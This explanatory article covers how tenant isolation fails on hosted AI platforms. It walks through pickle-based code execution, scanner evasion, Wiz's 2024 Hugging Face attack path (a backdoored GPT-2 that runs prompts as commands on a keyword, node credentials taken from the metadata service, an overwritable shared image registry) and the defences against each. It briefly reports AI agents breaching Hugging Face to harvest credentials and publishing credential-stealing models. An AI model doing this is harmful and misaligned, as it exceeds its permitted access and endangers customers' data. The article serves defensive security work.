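# Cross-tenant isolation breaks in hosted AI model platforms

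## How hosted model platforms put many customers on shared machines

A hosted AI platform is an online service that stores machine-learning models for its customers and runs them on computers the provider owns or rents. Hugging Face, Replicate, Google's Vertex AI and SAP AI Core all work this way. Customers don't need their own graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI) or staff to maintain them. They upload a model or pick one from a catalogue, then send it requests over the internet.

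Hosted model platforms usually run many customers' work on one pool of machines. Each customer, together with everything it runs and stores there, is called a *tenant*. Tenants do not choose their neighbours and mostly cannot see them, so each relies on the provider to keep the others out. This separation is called *tenant isolation*. Since 2024, security researchers have found several ways to break it, which let them use one tenant's workload to reach the models, prompts, data or credentials of others.

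### From upload to answer

Suppose a clinic has trained a model to summarise doctors' letters and wants a hosted platform to run it. The clinic provides the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, and the code that loads them and feeds them text. The platform needs all this in one package, called a *container image*, that will run on any of its machines. A running copy of the image is a *container*, a program that has its own view of files and processes but shares the host machine's kernel (the core of the operating system) with every other container there.

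Platforms differ in who builds the image. According to *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face and ModelScope build it themselves from the developer's source code, while Replicate asks developers to build it on their own machines and upload the result. When the platform builds the image, the customer's build instructions run on the provider's machines before the application starts. The finished image then goes to a *container registry*, the store from which machines fetch images to run. The security company Wiz, which worked with Hugging Face on its findings in 2024, saw that one internal registry there served many customers.

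All three platforms then use Kubernetes, open-source software that runs containers across a group of machines, to pick a machine. The group is called a *cluster*, and each machine in it is a *node*. Kubernetes places containers in *pods*, which hold one or more containers that share a network address. The clinic's container may well share a pod with a helper container that belongs to the provider. The *control plane*, which decides what runs where, consists of the provider's own systems, separate from the nodes that run customers' code.

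None of this keeps tenants apart by itself. According to *Multi-tenancy*, the Kubernetes project's guide to sharing clusters, the software has no built-in concept of a tenant, and by default every pod in a cluster can communicate with every other. Providers add isolation afterwards with network rules and permissions. Even then, according to AWS's guide *Tenant Isolation*, all tenants in a cluster share one control plane, and only the cluster itself is a strong security boundary.

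The software around the clinic's model also needs permission for tasks such as fetching the image or reading the weights from storage. It gets that permission from a *service identity*, an account for software rather than a person. Any code that runs under the identity can use its permissions. On a cloud machine, software can collect temporary credentials for such an identity from a *metadata service*, an internal address that supplies the machine with information about itself. (AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance metadata* describes Amazon's version.) The clinic's container may be able to reach the same address and collect credentials that belong to the node, not the clinic. Wiz described this access as a fairly common misconfiguration, or insecure default, in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service.

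Once the model is running, a doctor sends it a letter to summarize. According to Replicate's documentation, the platform treats each run of a model as a "prediction" with a status, such as starting, processing or succeeded. The request waits in a queue until a worker process takes it and passes the letter to the model. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* reports that one entry in Replicate's queue in early 2024 contained identifiers for the model, the customer's input, some data about the user who sent it, and an address for status updates. The doctor's software can check repeatedly whether the summary is ready, or the platform can notify that address. One queue held many customers' requests, so the letter has shared a queue with other tenants' prompts. It has quite possibly also shared a node with other tenants' programs.

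### Why providers share machines

The main reason to share machines among tenants is to save money. GPUs are expensive, and a loaded model occupies them even when nobody is using it. A provider could instead give each tenant its own machines, and Hugging Face sells dedicated infrastructure for production use.

In *ModelLess* (2026), Shi, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group measured how much capacity this wastes. They tracked about 1,000 little-used model services on roughly 4,000 GPUs. About 3,000 of those GPUs received no real requests in either of the two weeks observed, only automated health checks; the platform kept the models deployed for rollbacks and later tests. On the 1,100 GPUs with traffic in an ordinary week, putting a service to sleep after one minute without requests would have freed about 48% of GPU time. The study selected services that were rarely used, so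 these figures don't describe a whole fleet.

Utilisation differs in other fleets. *ROSE* (2026) reports average processor use of 18.9% on production serving GPUs, while *Global Simulation-Guided Dynamic Operator Scheduling for Efficient Multi-Tenant Model Serving* (2026) reports 64% average GPU utilisation on its trace. These measures aren't interchangeable, because a GPU can count as busy while most of its circuits wait. In *The GPU Needs an Operating System*, Nourai and Bastani (2026) loaded a large model as heavily as its response deadlines allowed and found the matrix-arithmetic units busy about 7% of the time. The units are mostly idle because generating each piece of text requires reading weights from memory, and the arithmetic finishes long before the next read does. Nourai and Bastani's company works on this problem, which is a reason for some caution about their remedy, but the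 memory bottleneck is structural.

Providers can share machines more closely when they can swap models quickly. Replicate switches off models that nobody has used for a while, and restarting one can take several minutes. Shi and colleagues instead keep an idle model's weights in the machine's main memory, which cuts the wait for one large model from over four minutes to about four seconds. In their replay of the week's traffic, recovery within seconds made about 38% of GPU time available to other work, compared with less than 8% when restarts took four minutes. This approach leaves one service's weights on a machine while another job uses its GPUs, so the two workloads must be isolated from each other.

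### Three kinds of service, and who supplies the program

Some platforms run models that customers upload. Some run training jobs, in which the customer supplies data and a training program and gets back a new or adjusted model. Others only let customers send text to the provider's own model. Many companies sell more than one of these services.

A customer who uploads a model is usually uploading a program, because several common model formats can run code when a machine loads them. A training job is a program by definition. The platform runs these programs as a paid service, so an attacker can skip the hardest stage of an ordinary intrusion, which is getting any code to run at all, as senyuuri notes in *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of an online security course. The attacker still has to get out of the space the platform has assigned. One way is a *container escape*, gaining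 access from inside a container to the machine that runs it. Another is *lateral movement*, using access to one system to reach others, which may not require an escape if a shared queue or registry is already reachable over the network.

Training jobs add a risk of their own because they place credentials close to the customer's code. These jobs have to read training data and write a finished model back to the customer's account, and Gu and colleagues note that platforms authorise the writing with platform-managed user credentials.

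Services that accept only text are harder to attack, because an attacker must first find a flaw in the software that handles the text, but they are still not safe. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in systems that connect models to outside tools, describes leaks between tenants through ordinary software faults and through side channels, where a feature that saves work, such as a cache shared across users, reveals something about another user's activity. It suggests remedies such as switching off shared caches and keeping a separate document store for each tenant, though both lose some of the efficiency gained by sharing.

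The distinction also protects text-only customers less than it seems to, because a shared component is exposed to whatever any tenant near it is allowed to do. On a platform that runs several services on the same machines, a customer who only types prompts may share a queue with one who uploads programs. Wiz concluded that the flaw at Replicate would have exposed the prompts and results of all the platform's customers, however they used it.

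### What an attacker could gain

Weights are the obvious target for theft because they can be very expensive to train and a copy runs as well as the original. A March brief from the Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank, lists them among the assets that AI companies concentrate in the cloud, along with proprietary training data, research methods and the settings used to adapt a model. For the imaginary clinic, a leak of the training data would be worse than a leak of the weights, because the data consists of patients' letters.

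Prompts and answers are also sensitive, and because new ones keep arriving, access to a queue exposes whatever customers send while that access lasts. Cloud credentials can matter even more, because customers often give a platform keys to their own storage and databases elsewhere, so a breach can cause damage beyond the platform. In the 2024 SAP AI Core case that senyuuri recounts, researchers reached customers' training datasets and their credentials for outside cloud services.

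An attacker with write as well as read access could replace another tenant's image in the registry, so that the attacker's program runs the next time that tenant's container starts. The attacker could also change an answer on its way back to the user. A doctor reading an altered summary, for example, would have no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

### What counts as a cross-tenant break

*Cross-tenant access* means reading, changing or running something that belongs to another customer of the same platform. A *cross-tenant break* is a flaw in the provider's systems that gives one customer such access. Focal Security similarly defines a cross-tenant vulnerability as a flaw in the provider's shared infrastructure that breaches the separation between customers.

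A case in which a customer publishes a password by mistake does not meet the first condition. Gu and colleagues scanned 972,546 public applications on their three platforms and found thousands that leaked credentials. Most such leaks need no failure of isolation, since the secret was already public. However, the scan flagged 936 applications that potentially leaked secrets through publicly readable activity logs, even though their developers had followed the official instructions for handling secrets. It would be unfair to blame those developers, because the platform had made the logs public. These cases come close to a cross-tenant break, even though nobody had to leave their own workload to exploit them.

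Privilege escalation inside one customer's account fails the second condition because the intruder gains broader permissions but still reaches only that customer's resources. senyuuri illustrates the difference with managed notebooks, which are web pages where users write and run code. Attacks on notebooks in Amazon's SageMaker and Google's AI Hub gave the attacker the notebook's own permissions but no access beyond the account that owned it. The flaw in Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB, by contrast, was a cross-tenant break. Its notebook service accepted requests without checking who sent them, so anyone who held a particular identifier, which Microsoft had never treated as secret, could read and rewrite another customer's notebook.

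Reaching the provider's internal systems falls in between. It is serious and often the last step before reaching other customers' property, but researchers who stop there have not shown that they could have accessed that property.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Much of the public record consists of authorised intrusions, in which researchers attack a platform, report what they find and publish after the fix. An authorised intrusion proves that a path existed, but not how common such paths are or whether anyone else used this one. Researchers also stop short of real harm. At Replicate, Wiz tampered with a request from a second account of its own. The way the queue worked strongly suggests that other customers' requests were equally exposed, but nobody tested this on another customer's request.

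Repeated tests come closer to measuring how common isolation flaws are. Ben Sasson (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, followed one new flaw through two platforms. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, examined 32 clusters at 25 providers, most of them "neoclouds", younger companies that rent out GPUs. The clusters were not a random sample, because the providers supplied them for a published rating. The testers looked mainly for publicly known flaws and incorrect settings. Their most serious result was running code across the tenant boundary, which they did in one scenario, between two tenants they owned.

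Clean results need the same care. In a June 2026 study, Gu and colleagues checked three platforms for known failures of isolation between applications, including exposed service credentials and gaps in network separation, and found none. In July, intruders used a malicious dataset to enter Hugging Face through the system that processes uploaded data, which those checks had not covered. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruders, which were AI agents, then harvested credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models were involved. Gu and colleagues also mention that in 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access that compromised multiple users' secrets, such as access tokens. These incidents show that attacks on such platforms happen outside authorised research, but the few that become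 public cannot be used to estimate how often they occur.

Researchers studying managed cloud services can see less of the system. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that Google runs parts of Vertex AI in its own projects, which hold the clusters, containers and service identities behind a customer's job. An outside researcher can see only the parts that the job can reach. Such a study can show that an identity has too many permissions without establishing whose data it can access.

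Frameworks such as PEACH, which Wiz built from its earlier cloud research, turn past failures into a method for reviewing a design. A design can pass that review and still fail when somebody attacks the running system.

Only the providers can see the whole platform and its logs. Their statements are useful but need close reading. Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with its public models, datasets and applications, which describes only what investigators found. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data was stolen. Providers also choose much of what becomes public. The Atlantic Council found that cloud companies do not comprehensively disclose flaws that require no action from customers. Providers can often fix cross-tenant breaks without any such action, so the number of published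 cases is a poor guide to the actual number.

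## Why an uploaded model has to be treated as a program

A trained model is mostly numbers, which software has to arrange into the right structure before the model can be used. One popular way of saving models puts instructions for doing this in the same file. Any machine that loads the file carries out those instructions, which makes loading it riskier than just reading numbers. On a hosted platform, this means the provider's machine runs instructions supplied by a customer.

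### How a pickle file runs code

Most machine-learning developers work in Python, whose built-in format for saving objects is *pickle*. An object is any structure a program holds in memory, such as a model with its layers and settings. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, saves them as pickle data inside an archive file.

A pickle file is a list of small instructions for rebuilding an object. Python follows them in order, keeping the unfinished parts on a pile called the *stack*. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions by what they do. Some look up a function (a named piece of code) and put it on the stack, some call that function with inputs that the file also supplies, and others alter existing objects. When the instructions end, Python returns whatever is on top of the stack as the loaded model.

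Legitimate models need these function calls. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that saves a *tensor* (an array of numbers, here the weights) as a call to a function that reads the numbers from another file. Python makes the call during loading and puts the result where the tensor belongs. An attacker can name a different function, such as one that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call that too. The attacker's code therefore runs while the model is loading, before anyone can ask for a prediction.

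Adding such code to somebody else's model is also easy. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, took models from Hugging Face and inserted code that wrote a harmless text file. The code ran in 8,190 of the 8,604 pickle-based files they tried, and most of the failures came from missing software libraries.

Since late 2024, PyTorch's loader has by default called only functions on a short approved list, which stops the simple version of the attack but also blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories (online folders that each hold a model's files) that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them contained at least one model that the restricted loader rejects. Some libraries switch the restriction off, as the language-processing library flair does to load its own models.

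### Other uploads that run

Pickle is only one way to get hostile code onto a platform, though it gets most of the attention. A container image is already a program, and if the platform builds the image, hostile code in the build file can also run.

Users often submit a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a half-trained model, along with a training job's program. Casey and colleagues point out that safetensors, the main safer format, cannot store the state of a training run, so developers who need that state have a reason to stay with pickle. Converting a checkpoint to another format can also be dangerous. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a conversion function that could run text from a malicious checkpoint as code.

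Some models also come with custom code. Existing libraries can't assemble a new kind of model, so the researchers who invent it publish Python files alongside the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and running models, is supposed to run those files only if the user turns on a setting called *trust_remote_code*. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7%. Those repositories include prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1.

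The setting makes sense for someone who downloads a stranger's model and can decide whether to trust it. On a hosted platform, the customer may be the stranger who supplied the model and would willingly turn the setting on, so it protects the provider only if the provider controls it.

Datasets can also carry code, because some come with a loading script. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites three months of monitoring on Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models and several poisoned dataset scripts. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face also began with a malicious dataset.

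### What counts of public models show

In an early count in March 2024, Casey and colleagues examined the 4,023 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face and found 22,834 model files, of which 59% used formats they classed as unsafe. Their definition was broad enough to include ONNX, a format limited to a fixed set of operations, which Digregorio and colleagues consider unlikely to let an attacker run arbitrary code. Pickle-based files alone made up about 38%.

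A year later, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Together, those repositories received 2.1 billion downloads a month, mostly for repositories that also offered a safetensors copy. Repositories with only pickle models received a little over 400 million.

In October 2026 Qin and colleagues reported a much lower figure, 9.3%, or 929 of 10,023 repositories. They too looked only at repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, but counted only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures suggest that developers of new models have largely stopped using pickle. They don't show that pickle use fell by four-fifths in 18 months, because the earlier figure included years of older models. The old files are still available, and a platform that lets customers run any public model will be asked to load them.

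Counting malicious files is harder, and the results depend heavily on the method. Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 model files inside a container and recorded what each one did. Their tracer flagged 86 files, and they found 14 of those to be malicious after reading the records by hand. Nine of the 14 opened a connection that would give an outsider control of the machine. Others did something trivial, such as listing a folder's contents, and were probably tests.

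Automated scans produce much bigger numbers. According to figures that Digregorio and colleagues quote, the security company Protect AI had found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. An issue may be no more than a function that the scanner flags as risky. By contrast, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones. Two of these hid a Windows program in a part of the file that loaders ignore, so loading the model would not have started it.

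A snapshot also misses anything the hub has already removed. Two days before that scan, Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories that an AI agent had used to publish credential-stealing models (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026).

Malicious public models seem to be rare, but that should reassure hosting providers much less than people who download models. An attacker targeting a provider can upload a private model, as the researchers who tested Hugging Face in 2024 did, and no count of public files will include it.

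### Why scanners miss things

Scanners are the most widely deployed protection against malicious pickle files, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Hugging Face runs several and keeps adding more; VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear on the site too. Most pickle scanners read the file without loading it, pick out the functions it names, and compare them with lists of safe or dangerous functions.

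Checking function names is a weak test because a harmless model and a malicious one can call the same function for different purposes. When Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. All 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" were among those 706 harmless models.

Scanners also let malicious files through. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) presents attacks that evaded ten scanners and the checks on four model hubs, though not every attack worked on every scanner. The most successful method had a 63% evasion rate across the scanners and also got past PyTorch's restricted loader. Such attacks generally work because no list of dangerous functions is complete and an attacker can sometimes change what an approved name refers to. In other cases, the scanner and the loader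 unpack the same file differently, so the scanner doesn't check the part that will run.

Qin and colleagues built a better scanner that examines how a file uses each function. In their tests, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones. But they assembled the test set themselves, and attackers have had little time to adapt to it.

Even a perfect pickle scanner would miss hostile code in other types of files. Siddiq and colleagues ran four common scanning tools on repositories with custom code, and the tools reported nothing in the Python files that run during loading. One repository in the November 2026 case contained only hostile code and configuration, with no weights, and Hugging Face's site showed no warning.

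### Ban pickle, or warn about it?

In a statement accompanying Wiz's research in 2024, Hugging Face said it could ban pickle, do nothing, or find a middle ground. It chose the middle ground "for now", though dropping pickle later was "not out of the question". The company would scan files, label the risky ones, promote safetensors and isolate the areas of its platform where models run. It argued that many uses of pickle were low-risk and that developers found it familiar and convenient. It also complained, with some justification, that large technology and security companies had left it to work out a solution mostly alone.

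Critics thought the warnings were too weak. Wiz noted that Hugging Face would still run a pickle model on its own infrastructure after its scanner had flagged the file as dangerous. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) says that people who download models have "little to no protection" beyond a small tag next to the file.

Part of this dispute comes from treating the site's users and the provider as a single potential victim. A person browsing the site can read the warning and choose another model, but the provider's machine loads the file whether or not it has a label. For the provider, the useful measure on Hugging Face's list is separating the areas where models run.

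Refusing to run every flagged file would have worked badly for Hugging Face, though the case for refusal is strong when a scanner finds something plainly hostile. PickleScan flagged a quarter of the harmless models that Qin and colleagues tested, and an attacker who had studied the scanner could still evade it.

A ban on new pickle uploads would be less disruptive now than in 2024, because fewer developers depend on the format. Old models are harder to deal with, because converting a pickle file requires loading it. Hugging Face ran an automated conversion service, and *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how the security company HiddenLayer built a malicious model that let it impersonate the service. An attacker could have used the same method to propose changes to other people's models under the service's trusted name.

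### What safetensors removes, and what it leaves

Safetensors, Hugging Face's replacement for pickle, is now the default format on its platform. A Safetensors file has a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the tensors, followed by the raw numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*. The file contains no functions to call. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure, partly because independent auditors have examined it.

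Because of this simplicity, the weights come without the model's design. The loading software has to get the number of layers and the connections between them from elsewhere, usually a separate configuration file. A carelessly written library can turn that file into a new way to run code.

In January 2026 Unit 42 described flaws of this kind in libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple. All three passed text from a model's configuration to Hydra, a tool that assembles parts of a program from a written description. The developers meant the text to name parts of their own libraries, but Hydra would call any function named there. The Salesforce and Apple libraries worked only with safetensors. With Apple's library, an attacker could put the hostile text in the header of the safetensors file itself, which the format allows because it treats the text as data. The developers fixed the flaws,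 and as of December 2025 Unit 42 had found no attacks that used them.

A more serious flaw affected Transformers itself. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) dates its public disclosure to 4 June 2026, three months after the fix. According to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection*, the library copied every field of a model's configuration file into memory, including internal fields that only the library was supposed to set. One of these fields selected the code for a core calculation and could point to another repository on Hugging Face. The library would then download and run that repository's Python code, even if the user had left *trust_remote_code* off. The developers had protected the public version of this field but overlooked the internal one.

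An attacker could therefore publish a model with safe weights and still run code on the machines of people who loaded it. The attack worked only if users had also installed an optional package called kernels. Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions over 27 weeks, but only about 1.7 million of kernels. The kernels figure is the better guide to exposure, although Pluto is right that machines with powerful GPUs were more likely to have the package.

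The custom-code setting had other failures in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) records a second flaw in Transformers that let a model's repository override the setting. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports three more in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder case, in which the library saved a stranger's code to disk before asking for permission but didn't run it until permission was given.

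### If every weight file were safe

A provider could accept only safetensors files for model designs already built into its software, refuse containers, build files and custom code, and check each configuration file against a list of permitted fields. Its customers would then be uploading something close to data. Many would hardly notice the restrictions, because few repositories carry custom code.

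This provider would have a much smaller problem, but it would still depend on its loader having no serious flaws. A list of permitted fields would have blocked the attack Pluto found, but such checks fail too. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras and Skops, two Python libraries that describe models in a plain data format and check the description before loading it. They found six flaws that let a model run code anyway. When they reported one of them, Google's security team replied that it would no longer treat Keras's "safe mode" as a security boundary, though the Keras developers fixed the flaw. Digregorio and colleagues concluded that a file format cannot guarantee safe loading. Even the strict provider should therefore plan for a customer's upload to run code.

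Most hosted platforms are far less strict because running customers' code is part of what they sell. A hostile customer on these platforms can upload a program directly and doesn't need a poisoned weight file.

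## Hugging Face, 2024: from a private model to the cluster and the shared image registry

Wiz's researchers tested Hugging Face by acting as hostile customers, and found two ways out of the environment the platform had assigned them. They used a model to obtain the identity of the machine running it, and an application's build file to reach an image registry that customers shared. Both flaws were in the platform, not in the models as the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft* suggests. According to that article, Wiz showed Hugging Face the findings before publishing them on 4 April 2024.

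### A private copy of GPT-2

The first path went through the Inference API, which lets people try a model on Hugging Face's website without installing anything. Wiz copied GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and the configuration files that told Hugging Face how to run it. The researchers changed the pickle file so that loading it would open a connection through which they could type commands. They uploaded the model as private and sent it a request, which caused Hugging Face's machine to load the file and open the connection.

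Opening a new connection for every check was inconvenient, so Wiz built a version of the model that, once loaded, altered the Python code that handled its answers. The model still replied normally to ordinary questions, but when a prompt contained a secret keyword, the machine ran the rest of the prompt as a command.

So far, Wiz had only a program running inside a pod, as any customer of a code-running service would. The pod was in a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS).

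### From the pod to the machine's identity

Every node in an EKS cluster needs permission to join the cluster, fetch images and give pods their network addresses, so Amazon attaches a service identity to each node. Wiz could reach the metadata service from its pod and used it to get that identity's credentials.

Those credentials worked in Amazon's cloud, but Wiz still needed a way to use them in Kubernetes. AWS's *Identity and Access Management* describes the method EKS provides. A program signs a short request with its Amazon credentials and sends it to the cluster as a token. The cluster has Amazon confirm who signed the request, then looks up what that identity may do in Kubernetes. By default, a node's identity gets the permissions that Kubernetes reserves for nodes. The cluster checks only the signature, so it treats a customer's program that holds the node's credentials the same as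 the node's own software.

To make a valid token, Wiz needed the cluster's name. The researchers tried several guesses based on the name of the node's identity, but all failed. Then they noticed that the identity could also list machines in the Amazon account, another default permission, and that a label on the machines included the cluster's name.

Wiz could now act as the node. It listed all the pods in the cluster, looked up its own pod and read that pod's secrets. A Kubernetes *secret* is a stored password, key or similar item that the cluster supplies to a pod. Wiz took these secrets as proof that an attacker could move laterally within the cluster.

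Kubernetes does limit this, because a node may read only those secrets that relate to pods placed on it, according to the Kubernetes documentation page *Using Node Authorization*. The limit helps less on a shared platform, where one node can run pods for several customers and an attacker can keep uploading models until some of them land on other nodes. Kubernetes has since added another restriction, and from version 1.34 a node can by default read only its own entry in the cluster's list of machines.

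In the steps Wiz published, the researchers took the host machine's identity over the network while their code stayed inside its container. Wiz's introduction describes the attack as using container escape techniques, but this was not an escape in the strict sense. It required no flaw in the kernel or container software, so keeping both fully up to date would not have prevented it.

The node's identity may also have let Wiz fetch container images, though Wiz does not report using it that way. By default, this identity can fetch every image in the Amazon account's own registry, according to Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials*.

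### Why the default settings allowed it, and how a hop limit helps

Version 1 of the metadata service answers a simple request. Version 2, which Amazon introduced in 2019, requires software to ask for a session token first and send it with every later request. The network packet that returns the token carries a counter, whose starting value is called the *hop limit*. Amazon set it to 1 by default. Any machine or program that forwards a packet subtracts 1 from the counter and discards the packet if the result is zero, so by default the token reaches only software running directly on the machine.

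AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes the hop limit as protection for machines accidentally set up to forward outsiders' traffic. It also happens to work on containers, because a pod normally has its own network, separate from the machine's, and the machine has to forward every reply to the pod. With a hop limit of 1, the machine discards the token before the pod receives it.

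This was a problem for ordinary containerized applications, many of which relied on the node's identity for their Amazon permissions. In August 2020 Amazon therefore raised the limit to 2 on new and updated EKS node groups (AWS, *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2*, 2020). It also left version 1 on unless customers disabled it. Pods could then get the node's credentials through either version.

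The default made sense for a company running its own applications in its own cluster. In that setting, a pod that borrows the node's permissions is untidy and somewhat risky. But Hugging Face was using the same kind of cluster to run programs written by strangers, and the default was plainly wrong for that purpose.

Wiz advised enabling version 2 of the metadata service with a hop limit. Taken literally, that advice leaves version 1 available, and AWS warns that a pod that cannot get a session token may fall back on version 1, which doesn't need one. The provider has to both require version 2 and set the hop limit to 1. Datadog counts a cluster's machine settings as secure only if they do both, and suggests a network rule that blocks metadata requests as a second layer of protection.

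With those settings, Wiz's code would still have run, but it could not have collected the node's credentials from the metadata service, and the rest of the published attack path depended on them. The drawback is that pods can no longer use the node's permissions, so the provider has to give each pod that relied on them its own service identity. EKS supports this, and it is better practice anyway. Turning the metadata service off would be simpler, but some of the node's own software needs it.

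A hop limit does not stop an attacker who has escaped to the machine, or one in a pod that the provider has configured to share the machine's network, because the reply then needs no forwarding.

Amazon's defaults have improved since 2020, but unevenly. According to AWS's *Upgrade from Amazon Linux 2 to Amazon Linux 2023*, managed node groups on the newer operating system require version 2 and have a hop limit of 1 if the customer accepts the standard launch settings. With a custom machine image, the default limit is still 2. A provider that prepares its own images, perhaps to include GPU software, could easily miss the difference.

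### Spaces: a confined application and an exposed build

The second path went through Spaces, which hosts customers' applications. The customer supplies a *Dockerfile*, which contains the instructions for building an image and specifies the program to start once the image is built.

Wiz first put its code in the program that Hugging Face would start. It ran, but after exploring the environment, the researchers judged it "quite restrictive and isolated". They then moved the code into the build instructions, hoping it would run somewhere else, and it did.

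Wiz's researchers checked the build machine's network connections and found one to an internal container registry, where builds store their results. The registry also held other customers' images, and its permissions were so broad that Wiz could read and overwrite every image available there from a build. Wiz recommends that providers require authentication "even for internal container registries", which suggests that this one accepted any client that could reach it over the network, although Wiz doesn't say so explicitly.

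A build is harder to confine than a finished application because it must write to the registry, which the application never needs to contact. On Spaces, the customer's instructions ran during the build, so an attacker could run code there however well the application was confined.

In its statement, Hugging Face said that Wiz was able to run code because of pickle. That is accurate for the Inference API, but the Spaces path involved no model file, so an earlier ban on pickle would have left the registry just as exposed.

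### How a shared registry connects tenants

A container image consists of layers, which are bundles of files, and a list of those layers. A registry offers two ways to refer to an image. A *tag* is a readable label such as "latest" or "v1.2", and anyone with write permission can move it to a different image. A *digest* is a long number calculated from the image's contents. Changing even one file produces a different digest, so a digest always refers to the same image.

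An agent on the node, rather than the customer who owns the application, usually fetches the application's image when a container is about to start. How often the agent contacts the registry depends on the image's tag. In OKD, a version of Kubernetes, the agent by default checks the registry at every start if the tag is "latest", according to OKD's *image pull policy*. With any other tag, it uses the copy already on the machine, if there is one. Even when it checks, the agent downloads nothing if its copy has the right digest, according to Kubernetes. Overwriting a tag therefore doesn't affect running containers. It takes effect at some later start, often on a machine that has never held the image.

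Suppose the clinic from earlier runs its letter summariser on a platform with a registry like the one Wiz found. On Monday, the platform builds the clinic's image and stores it under the tag "letters:stable". On Tuesday, another customer submits a build containing hostile code. The code reads the clinic's image, adds a small program to it and stores the result under the same tag. The clinic's container keeps running from Monday's image and nobody notices a change.

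On Thursday, the machine fails and the platform moves the summariser to a different node. That node has no copy of the image, so its agent requests "letters:stable" and receives the attacker's version. The platform starts the container and gives it the clinic's storage keys, as usual. The summaries look the same as before, but the added program sends each letter to the attacker.

Read access alone would have let the attacker copy the clinic's code and any weights or passwords in the image, but it would have exposed only what the image contained at the time. Write access let the attacker run a program as the clinic, with access to the keys that the platform supplies only when the container starts and to every letter that arrives afterwards. Confining running applications gave no protection against this, because the attacker's program was already inside the clinic's container.

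Three defences could have interrupted this sequence. Per-tenant permissions are the most useful because they can block theft as well as tampering, and they would have stopped the sequence on Tuesday. If the registry let each build write only to its own customer's images, the attacker's upload would have failed. Applying the same rule to reading would also have prevented the attacker from copying the clinic's image.

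Fetching the image by a fixed digest would have stopped the attack on Thursday. The platform could record the digest of Monday's image and tell every node to use it instead of the tag, which Kubernetes recommends to ensure that a pod always runs the same version. The node would then fetch the original image even if the tag pointed to another one. For this to work, the platform must store the record where customers' builds can't reach it and take the digest directly from the clinic's build. If it looks up the tag later, it may record the attacker's image.

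A signature check would also take effect on Thursday. The platform signs each image it builds, and the cluster starts only images with a valid signature. But the attacker is also a customer, so the platform builds and signs the attacker's own images, and the attacker could place one of those under the clinic's tag. The signature therefore has to identify which customer the image belongs to, and the cluster has to check that as well. The signing key must also stay off the machines that run customers' build instructions.

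Attackers do overwrite tags in practice. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) describes a case on Docker Hub, a public registry. On 22 April 2026, someone used credentials stolen from the security company Checkmarx to replace the images behind five existing tags of KICS, a tool that checks configuration files for security mistakes. The replacement images still ran these checks, but they also sent the findings, which often include passwords, to the attacker. Docker spotted the change within about half an hour, and a small number of users had downloaded the malicious images.

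Permissions would not have helped there, because the stolen credentials were valid, but anyone who had pinned the image by its digest would have been safe. Docker also told users to delete stored copies, since correcting a tag doesn't remove an image that a machine has already downloaded. The clinic's new node would likewise keep starting the attacker's version from its own disk even after the provider had repaired "letters:stable".

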